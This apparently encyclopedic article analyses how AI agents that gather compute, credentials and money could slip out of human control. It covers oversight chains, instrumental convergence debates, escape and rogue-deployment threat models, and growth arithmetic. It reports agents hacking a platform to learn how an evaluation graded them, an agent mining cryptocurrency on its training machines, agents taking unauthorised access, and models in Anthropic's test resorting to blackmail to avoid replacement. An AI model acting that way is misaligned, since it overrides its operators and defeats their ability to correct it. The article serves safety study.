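# Loss of control over AI agents that accumulate resources: speed, low visibility and the difficulty of intervening

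## What does it mean to lose control of an agent that gathers resources?

In AI safety research, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. The concern is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

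One version of the concern is that an AI agent with a narrow objective may gather computing power, money or access to systems, or copy itself, before the people responsible for it notice or can correct it. This could happen even if the agent is neither hostile to people nor cleverer than they are, as long as resources help it with its task and people react too late.

### Agents and their resources

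An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, with little human direction. A language model alone only produces text, so a developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that supplies a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a call to one of the tools, the program executes it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write its next call. This loop runs until the model reports the task complete or reaches a limit, or until somebody stops it. The person in charge may type one sentence at the start and read one summary at the end, with several hundred actions in between.

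Suppose a firm rents its servers from a cloud provider and tells an agent to cut the monthly bill by a third without slowing the firm's website. The agent can read the billing records. It also has a credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) that lets it start servers and shut them down. It first lists the servers and finds forty, eleven of them idle. It shuts one down, checks that the website still responds, and moves on to the next.

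The servers and the credential are both resources. A resource here is anything useful for many different goals, such as computing power ("compute"), money, credentials, access to systems, running copies of the agent, or human help. Unlike a human employee, an AI agent needs compute to run at all. With more compute, more copies of the agent can run, or copies can work for longer.

Resources are worth tracking because an agent can use one kind to get another. With money it can rent compute, and with compute it can run copies of itself that do paid work or search for credentials. A credential may open an account with money or compute in it. People can supply what software cannot get for itself, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed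 users into granting them further access. A cap on a single resource is therefore less effective than it looks. A firm that watches only its agent's spending will not notice if the agent collects passwords without spending anything. Resources are also practical to study, because an investigator can count servers and credentials without first settling why the agent acquired them.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's "access", meaning the channels and resources through which it can affect the world, from its "permissions", meaning its authorisations to take particular actions. In the firm's case, the credential might also open an old account that the staff once used for tests. The agent could then use that account without authorisation, because nobody had blocked it. Much of the trouble with resource-gathering agents starts when they can reach more than anyone meant them to have.

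### Oversight as a chain

Oversight is people's ability to observe what an agent does, understand it, and correct or stop it in time. It requires five successive steps. Something must record the agent's act, someone must notice the record, understand it and decide what to do, and an intervention must then stop the act or reverse its effects. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control more generally as a repeating loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The five steps divide "sensing" into recording, noticing and understanding because people can miss an agent's activity at any of those points.

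Now suppose the agent starts twenty extra machines in the old test account to analyse the firm's usage faster. Costs in that account do not count towards the bill the agent has to cut.

The record may be missing. Storing logs costs money, so an agent told to save money could switch off logging in the test account as another saving, even if no one meant to hide anything.

Even when a record exists, people may not notice it. The entry about twenty new machines sits among tens of thousands of others with no alarm set, and the first visible sign is an invoice at the end of the month. Chin and colleagues list such lagging indicators, along with distortion and insufficient detail, among the ways sensing fails. In practice, recorded behaviour often goes unnoticed. The AI evaluation organisation METR keeps a list of real cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and scores each for deception and for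 overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Twenty-five of the cases combined the two, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. Yet in none of the cases then on the list had an agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case, though this helps only where such monitoring is in place.

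An engineer who notices the machines may still misunderstand them and assume that a colleague started them, especially if the agent's summary describes them as "temporary capacity for usage analysis". That description would be true, but it would omit that nobody approved the machines and that their cost is not counted in the target.

Someone then has to decide what to do. The engineer may lack the authority to halt a project that the finance department ordered, or may fear that the website now depends on the new machines. Chin and colleagues count paralysis and rigidity among the failures of decision-making, and a firm can suffer from either even when it has all the relevant facts.

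An intervention can also fail. Revoking the agent's credential does not stop machines that are already running scheduled jobs, and shutting those machines down does not restore data the agent deleted to save on storage. In Chin and colleagues' terms, an intervention may come at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

The response delay is the time from an agent's first unwanted act until an intervention takes effect, so it includes the time spent at every link. If the invoice arrives after three weeks, the engineer needs two days to understand it and the managers need four more to agree, the delay is 27 days even though no link failed. Chin and colleagues treat too little reaction time as a separate failure from too little reach, because people can sense, decide and act correctly and still lack the capacity to keep up.

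The early links depend on visibility, which is how well the people able to intervene know what an agent is doing, where, and for whom. Speed determines how much the agent gains while people work through all five links.

### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, a system undermines the measures meant to constrain it, for instance by concealing what it does, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions or other important functions that they stop exercising control. Their chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind, which they say requires that the system has sufficient capabilities, that it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and that people deploy it where it has or can gain the opportunity to do so.

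In the cloud example, active loss would occur if an engineer revoked the agent's credential and the agent carried on with another one it had found. Passive loss would occur if the firm required an engineer to approve each change, but the engineer began approving proposals without reading them after the first two hundred were sound.

Some experimental evidence supports this second pattern, known as automation bias, which is the tendency to over-rely on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Skills can also fade. In a clinical study cited by Bengio and colleagues, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI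 help had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support arrived. Neither study involved people supervising agents, but checking hundreds of linked actions takes far more effort than checking one label, so there is little reason to expect supervisors of agents to do better.

Passive loss of control can lead to active loss of control. In the passive phase, an agent may collect machines and credentials without meeting or offering any resistance, because nobody is looking. The active phase, if it comes, begins when someone tries to correct the agent, which may by then hold resources that make correction harder. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough to stop them from reliably achieving their goals. They also hold that this can happen with AI that falls far short of superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond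 that of humans. Other researchers apply the idea of passive loss of control to whole societies and call it gradual disempowerment.

### How bad, and of what type?

Writers disagree about how much has to go wrong before something counts as loss of control. Stix and colleagues compared definitions from laws, policy documents and research papers and found no consensus. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which might already describe the firm's agent with its twenty extra machines. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and the agent falls far short of that. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily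 treat the loss as irreversible. Some authors limit the term to AI more intelligent than humans, while Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

The looser use of "loss of control" has become more common. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies the phrase to the agent incidents of 2026. In the most prominent of these, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Calling these incidents "loss of control" does not mean that they meet Bengio and colleagues' definition.

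Stix and colleagues propose to speak of degrees instead. They took 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and placed each on two axes. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence covers how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm. From this they derive three degrees:

- **Deviation:** an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and that stays below the economic threshold at which US authorities count an event as national in scale.
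- **Bounded loss of control:** an event that causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** an event of maximal severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

The boundaries are intended to be approximate, and the middle category, bounded loss of control, is very wide. It ranges from a costly national emergency to almost anything short of extinction. The phrase "extremely costly or impossible" in Bengio and colleagues' definition covers both bounded and strict loss of control. An agent's use of unauthorised servers for a month is a deviation. It would approach bounded loss only if, say, copies of the agent had spread across many providers and firms had to take important services offline to remove them.

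For an agent that gathers resources, persistence is the more informative dimension. Idle servers and unused passwords harm hardly anyone, but they can make a later harm harder to interrupt. Stix and colleagues call the dangerous version of this a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have acquired, or could acquire on their own, enough access, permissions, resources and capabilities to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that a system's behaviour conflicts with what people intended, or a malfunction. They think it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat. They base this judgement on a theoretical model of possible futures and attach no probabilities to particular scenarios.

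Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classifies events by what the agent did rather than by their degree of seriousness, and names four types. *Breaking in* is gaining unauthorised access to someone's system, by technical means or by trickery. *Breaking out* is leaving a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. Sourbut says both have happened. He regards *full escape* and *infiltration from within* as still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". An agent that had fully escaped would run on machines beyond its developer's reach. An infiltrating agent would stay inside an organisation and use its access there for its own ends.

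Breaking into a system need not be a catastrophe. Sourbut notes that cybercrime already costs trillions of dollars a year and that societies largely manage it by finding and fixing weaknesses at least as fast as attackers find them. Full escape and infiltration are more worrying because both could produce a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposes to classify AI catastrophes by whether they involve one. An agent can break out of its sandbox for an hour and leave nothing running, but in a rogue deployment the agents keep working, and oversight cannot begin because the people who would have to notice them do not know there is anything to watch.

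### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting agents to slip out of control by accumulating resources rests on four premises.

1. **Agents gain from resources.** More compute, money or access helps with most objectives, including narrow ones, so an agent may gather them although nobody asked it to.
2. **Agents can acquire resources quickly.** They can take many steps, perhaps in many copies at once, within the time that people need to respond.
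3. **The acquisition is hard to see.** It leaves no record, or the record goes unread, or it looks like ordinary work.
4. **Late intervention is hard or fails.** Once an agent holds enough resources, the measures that would have stopped it at the start no longer do.

If all four premises hold, an agent may accumulate so many resources that people can no longer correct it, before anyone has done so. How likely this is depends on how strongly each premise holds for a given agent in a given setting.

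Speed and low visibility can partly substitute for each other. An agent that adds only one server a week will have about a hundred after two years if nobody looks. A fast agent in full view can do damage in the minutes before a person shuts it down. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) emphasizes visibility. After agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, AI companies moved quickly to tighten restrictions, but she argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do.

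The seriousness of the outcome depends on the premise about late intervention. If people could always switch an agent off and undo its work, even fast, unseen accumulation would end as a deviation that cost money. The premise that agents gain from resources has more to do with how often the problem arises. If it were false, agents would gather resources only through error or on someone's instructions.

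Sceptics dispute different premises of the argument. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find catastrophic loss of control implausible because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, while others expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. Doubts about capability count against the premises about speed and late intervention. Confidence in monitoring counts against the premise that resource acquisition is hard to see, but monitoring will work only if whoever sees the agent's activity also has the time and means to stop it.

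## Why would an agent with a narrow goal gather resources?

The premise that agents gain from resources rests mainly on an argument called instrumental convergence. Philosophers call a goal instrumental if an agent pursues it because it helps achieve another goal. The argument is that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals, including acquiring resources.

### The original argument

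Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so it gives a very low rating to any action that leads to shutdown. It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself, because more computing power lets it play better chess. It will do this even without hostility towards people if it has no reason to leave their machines alone.

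A later summary, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), argues that most goals require physical and computational resources and that more resources usually allow better outcomes, so a system that maximises its expected utility will adopt subgoals related to resources. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Omohundro thought that advanced systems would come to maximise it because other ways of choosing leave an agent open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources travelling in circles. A system able to rewrite itself would repair such a flaw.

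Most later writers discuss the version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On this view, people may be able to guess some of the means a highly intelligent system will use even if they can't guess its goal. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of much else they want.

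One of his examples is a system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. It might cooperate with people while that yielded the most decimals, and stop once it expected to calculate more without their help.

### A theorem about keeping options open

These arguments were informal, and critics suspected that they projected human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Each process has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy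 collects as much reward over time as possible.

They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best that an agent starting there could achieve:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from state s onwards. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent did not choose that state. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

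To illustrate the definition, suppose an agent can move either to a dead end, where it stays for ever, or to a junction leading to three rooms, where it can enter any one and stay. The agent optimises for long-run reward, so what it collects on the way hardly counts. If each of the four final places is equally likely to carry the highest reward, an optimal agent heads for the junction with a probability of 3/4, because three of the four places lie beyond it. This is true even though its reward function does not specifically favour junctions.

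The power of each position follows in the same way. Suppose every place has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent in the dead end can only get the reward there, which averages 1/2. An agent at the junction can pick the highest of three rewards, which averages 3/4.

The theorem uses a count instead of assuming equal likelihood. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be distributed over the four places in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the largest lies beyond the junction. Turner and his co-authors proved a general result of this type. Suppose that the long-run outcomes available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another. Then, under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In a toy environment with a dead end, this guaranteed that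 avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least half of the reshufflings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised this guarantee to three quarters.

Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, a player who dies immediately reaches only the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that are unrelated to the game's score.

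The theorem does not extend to money or computing power. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that give the future nearly full weight will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. They also describe one environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

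### From the theorem to trained agents

Companies build agents by training models, not by drawing a reward function at random and computing the optimal policy for it, and the trained models are rarely optimal. A deeper problem is that in reinforcement learning the reward adjusts the model during training, but the model need not end up pursuing reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and that he regards his own theorem paper as mistaken on this point.

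His paper with Tadepalli partly answers the difficulty, because it drops the requirement of optimality. It covers decision-making procedures that people can redirect from one goal to another by changing the procedures' parameters. At the fork, an agent that settles for any place that is good enough, and is equally likely to settle on each of the four, still passes through the junction three times in four. *The Veto Variable* lists three kinds of firm support for power-seeking: proofs about optimal policies, proofs about learned goals that make certain assumptions about training, and measurements from small grid-like environments. Whether the most capable models represent shutdown as a loss is still an open empirical question.

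In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about any real agent by counting reward functions. He argues that an agent has one set of values, which it did not get at random. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more ways to rearrange the values so that a crime ranks highest, but it does not make him any more likely to commit one.

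Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. On that reading, their theorem describes what to expect of an agent before anyone knows how its training went. Experiments are needed to determine how far training moves an agent from that starting point.

Thorstad has a second, more technical objection. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep and from which it can never return. By the theorem's own method of counting, most reward functions now favour Dreamland, so the danger has an easy fix. If a capable agent would instead treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, then the number of states was a poor guide to what agents will seek. A defender can answer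 that the relevant number is how many outcomes an agent's goal distinguishes. Money opens up outcomes that many goals distinguish, unlike the states in Dreamland. This answer preserves the everyday argument about resources, but it relies on an assumption about agents' goals that the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Bostrom's thesis starts from the claim that resources would help an agent reach its goal, and infers that the agent will probably pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his own ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, Thorstad would find money useful but does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. Thorstad adds that an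 argument for catastrophe has to establish much more, namely that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Gallow tests the inference by imagining a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asking which choices would be rational for it. He finds biases towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. The last bias resembles the result at the fork. If the agent can take a prize today and end the game, or wait and see a different prize tomorrow, it will probably wait, because it would stop only if today's prize beat all the later ones. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources, although he accepts that in particular decisions these may overlap with having more choices.

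The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers the best reply to both critics. Tarsney compares positions by the range of probabilities over outcomes that an agent could bring about from each. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals never does worse by choosing it. Under a somewhat stronger condition, nearly every such agent would accept a small risk to get there. Survival fits this pattern because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute fit it too, though Tarsney calls that connection more tenuous.

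He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose, which limits his own defence. An agent that finds most outcomes excellent will mainly want protection against the few bad ones, whereas one that finds most outcomes poor will want the ability to bring about the few good ones. Most real choices involve trade-offs of this sort, and the argument yields no prediction for them. The argument does hold for agents that have a good chance of nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome suits almost every goal.

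An unguarded credential comes fairly close to Tarsney's ideal case. Suppose the agent that is cutting a firm's cloud bill finds a working password to another account. Keeping a copy takes almost no effort and rules out none of its other actions. The main reasons not to take it would be the risk of discovery, which poor visibility reduces, and whatever weight the agent gives to staying within its authorisation. Gallow warns against assuming that a capable agent must see little downside to acquiring resources, because what counts as a downside depends on the agent's desires. An agent that cares enough about its permissions will leave the password alone, even if nobody is watching.

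In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin raises a different objection to the argument. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, so the argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither kind supports the conclusion that almost any superintelligence would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources. His objection is to that extreme conclusion, though, and no general theory of promotion is needed to see that an agent stuck on a task because it lacks a password is more likely to finish once it has one.

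### Bounded goals

An agent whose goal can be completed should need only a limited amount of resources to complete it. Gallow gives the example of a system that has to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would delay the delivery, so it would be irrational. Most tasks that people give to AI agents are closer to this one than to an endless task such as calculating the digits of pi.

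Bostrom had replied to this objection in a footnote. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be fully certain that it has succeeded. It could recount them, then build better instruments to verify the count, acquiring more resources for each round of checks. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

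The reply depends on extra resources having no relevant downside for the agent, a condition Bostrom himself states. Suppose the agent is 99% sure it has met its paperclip goal, and each recount, with any repairs, removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the agent treats the effort of each recount as equivalent to losing 0.1 points, it recounts once and stops. A deadline or a small penalty for using resources would have a similar effect.

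The objection is therefore strong against unlimited accumulation, at least where designers have built in such penalties. It is weaker against smaller excesses, because a bounded goal can still require more than anyone authorised. For example, the quickest way for an agent to cut a cloud bill by a third may be to use an account it was never supposed to use.

### A route that needs no lasting desire for power

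A more modest explanation for today's agents does not depend on random goals or superintelligence. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can grade. The agent attempts a task many times, the software scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose half of an agent's training tasks contain an obstacle, such as an expired password or a full disk, and the agent always passes the others. It will pass half of all tasks if it stops and reports every obstacle, but three quarters if it looks for a way round and finds one half the time. Training will therefore favour persistence, which customers also want from an agent. But a grader that checks only the finished work gives the same reward whether the agent got a new password from an administrator or from a file it wasn't authorised to open. Unless something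 in training penalises the unauthorised route, the agent learns to treat gaining extra access as part of the job.

Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, gives an agent another reason to gather resources. Thorstad describes an agent in a simulated garden that was rewarded when few dry tomatoes were visible. It put a bucket over its head so that it saw none, and stopped watering. An agent that works on computers might read the answers or alter the grading program, both of which require access. The more systems an agent can reach, the more such shortcuts it can take. The OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face fits this pattern.

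Training can also make an agent keep pursuing a means to its goal when doing so no longer helps. In another of Thorstad's examples, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad stresses that this was a very simple system and that a language model could easily explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. This is a good reason to think the model would understand the mistake, but a weaker reason to think it would avoid it, because training on task scores can reinforce an action that the model would reject if asked about it.

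This explanation makes different predictions from instrumental convergence. If an agent takes access only to finish its current task, it should take more when it meets obstacles, take less when it has a permitted way to ask for what it needs, and stop once the task is done. An agent with long-term aims might gather access that its task does not require. The task-based explanation does not fit every known case. ROME, an experimental agent, mined cryptocurrency on machines meant for its training, which gained it nothing obvious for its task.

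Even if an agent's reason to gather resources ends with its task, the extra machines and copied passwords may remain, and a later agent with a different task may find them.

### Anthropic's simulation of 16 models

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published an early test of whether models would act against their operators to protect a goal. It placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. Each model played an agent called Alex, which could read all the company's email and send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, Alex learned from the emails that the company would replace it later that day and that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In the main version, Alex also had an instruction to serve American interests, but the company was moving towards a global outlook and the replacement model shared its new aims.

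Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Several others did so much less often, including GPT-4o (15%) and Qwen3-235B (9%). Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after the researchers made a small addition to it. In a separate scenario, some models leaked confidential military designs to a competitor. Models often did such things despite direct orders not to.

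These rates do not show how often models would behave like this at work, because the researchers wrote the scenarios so that the harmful act seemed to be the only way to protect the model's goal. In the scenarios, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the rest of the board could not be reached. The prompts also asked the models to deliberate about their next steps. Models generally preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when they had them, and at the time Anthropic knew of no case of such harmful behavior in real use. The artificial set-up may have raised or lowered the rates. In one experiment, Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test.

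Anthropic's study does weaken one argument that misalignment is unlikely. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused, giving good moral reasons, and he took this as evidence that language models are unlikely to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm. But GPT-4o was among the models that sometimes resorted to blackmail in the study, and Anthropic found that models acknowledged ethical constraints in their reasoning and then acted against them. So a model's answer to a moral question is limited evidence of how it will act as an agent under pressure.

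These results are mixed evidence for instrumental convergence. A model with a goal to protect acted to avoid replacement, much as Omohundro's chess robot would. But some models also misbehaved when they had no assigned goal and the replacement was a better model with the same priorities. A purely instrumental reasoner would have had little reason to object, so something else must have contributed, perhaps patterns learned from human writing about self-preservation. The scenarios also did not measure whether models take more access than a task needs. Alex already had full access to the company's email, and the scenarios tested how it would use that access.

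## When does an agent's speed defeat human correction?

Spare machines and copied passwords do little harm if someone removes them in time, but the second premise of the argument is that an agent may acquire resources faster than people can respond. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave an early account of the general problem in his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

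### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

Wiener argued, contrary to a common assumption, that a machine can produce things people have not put into it, so they cannot count on being able to interfere with it at any time. His example was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

Wiener's argument applies even to machines that are no cleverer than people. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than humans, so people may understand how a machine did something only long after it has finished. Their criticism may then be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener compared this to driving, where the car may hit a wall before the driver has seen the danger and reacted.

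He added that a working control is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia can have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand because they cannot sense their body's position. People may likewise have a working off switch but learn too late that they should use it.

Another of Wiener's examples involves no great speed. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he finds out six months late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

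Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, unless it malfunctions, only what has gone into it can come out. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer specified.

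Samuel's reply is about where a machine's aims come from, but Wiener's argument is mostly about timing. Wiener's bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by doing what he told it. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" resemble what later writers called instrumental goals. His claim that they follow the programmer's rules was true of his checkers program, but it is less true of a model that learns its behaviour by training on a reward its developers set.

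Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", even though he credited computers with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain. Events up to then had supported him. He also noted that people had underestimated how hard it would be to connect computers to the real world, which had held back the automatic factory. This helps explain why his view had held up, since a computer of that time could calculate very fast but could buy, take or break little at that speed. By contrast, an AI agent with a cloud credential can now rent a server with one command.

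### Growth during the response delay

How much an agent gains before people stop it depends on its speed, on the response delay, and on whether its gains help it to gain more. If they do, its holdings may double at regular intervals. Suppose an agent starts with N₀ machines, its holdings double every T hours, and the response delay is D hours. When the intervention takes effect, the agent has

N = N₀ × 2^(D/T)

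For example, one agent might start with 10 machines and double that number every 12 hours, while another adds 10 machines every 12 hours.

| Response delay | Doubling every 12 hours | Adding 10 every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40 | 30 |
| 2½ days | 320 | 60 |
| 5 days | 10,240 | 110 |

After one day the two agents are hard to tell apart, but after five days the doubling agent has about 93 times as many machines as the steady one. Intervening after two and a half days instead of five cuts the steady agent's holdings by a little under half and the doubling agent's by a factor of 32. Quick intervention therefore makes a much bigger difference when growth compounds.

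Partial clean-ups also work differently against doubling and steady growth. The doubling agent doubles its machines twice a day, so a firm that cleans up once a day must remove 75% of them to keep the number level. If the firm removes 70%, the total still grows by a fifth each day, and the original 10 machines become about 62 after ten days. If it removes 80%, about one is left after ten days. Steady growth has no such threshold. If an agent adds 20 machines a day and the firm removes half of all its machines daily, the number left after each clean-up eventually settles at 20. If the firm removes only 10% daily, it settles at 180.

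The formula can also be turned round to give the longest delay that people can afford. If they can still deal with K machines but no more, they have to act within

D = T × log₂(K/N₀)

If the firm in the example can shut down 1,000 machines, it has about 80 hours. Investing in better tools that can shut down 10,000 gains it only another 40 hours. If the agent's doubling time falls from 12 hours to 6, the firm has half as much time in either case. Preparing for a larger clean-up therefore helps much less than one might expect, while slowing the agent's growth lengthens the available time in proportion to the doubling time.

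An agent's speed defeats human correction when its holdings double many times before anyone responds, or when the harm is done before anyone can respond at all. Exponential growth can be slow enough to correct. Holdings that double once a month grow by only about 12% in five days, so a firm that responds within five days can easily keep up. Harm can also outpace any response without any doubling, as in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 and the trading firm Knight Capital's losses of 2012, when automated trading did its damage in less than an hour.

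### Limits on exponential growth

In the earlier example of a firm whose agent started extra machines in an old test account, the response delay was 27 days. With that delay and a doubling time of 12 hours, the formula gives about 180 quadrillion machines, which is absurd. The formula leaves out at least four limits on real growth.

Saturation is one limit on an agent's growth. A cloud account has a quota, a network has a finite number of machines, and a company has a finite number of passwords. Growth towards a ceiling usually follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is almost exponential at first and then flattens. Without a ceiling, an agent that starts with 10 machines and doubles that number every 12 hours would have 40 after one day, 320 after two and a half days, and 10,240 after five days. With a ceiling of 500 machines, it would have about 38, 198 and 477 at those times.

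Observers can infer little about the ceiling from the early part of the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same statistical point about a different quantity: when only the left side of a logistic curve is available, small differences in the data can lead to wildly different estimates of where it will level off. A firm that knows its own quotas does not have to estimate this ceiling, which is one reason to set them.

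Costs also limit growth. Suppose an agent has $10,000, starts with 10 machines that cost $2 an hour each, and doubles their number every 12 hours. The money runs out after about 64 hours, with 320 machines running. The agent could keep doubling only if the machines earned more than they cost or somebody else paid for them. An agent that uses a stolen credential or a forgotten company account passes the cost to the account's owner. The growth then continues until the owner notices the bill or the provider blocks the account.

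Failed attempts also slow the agent's growth. If each machine tries once every 12 hours to obtain another and succeeds half the time, the total grows by half every 12 hours instead of doubling. After five days the agent has about 577 machines, roughly an eighteenth of what it would have if every attempt succeeded. This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is probably wrong for AI agents. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. Copies of the same agent may therefore all get stuck at the same obstacle, or all get past it.

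Defenders can also automate their response. If software caps the number of machines within 15 minutes of the first unwanted one, the doubling agent grows by less than 2% before the cap takes effect. But automation shortens only the steps it covers. If the software raises an alarm at once and then waits two days for an engineer's approval, the agent reaches 160 machines. Firms could let the software act without approval, but it would then sometimes shut down legitimate work.

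### Which resources could double?

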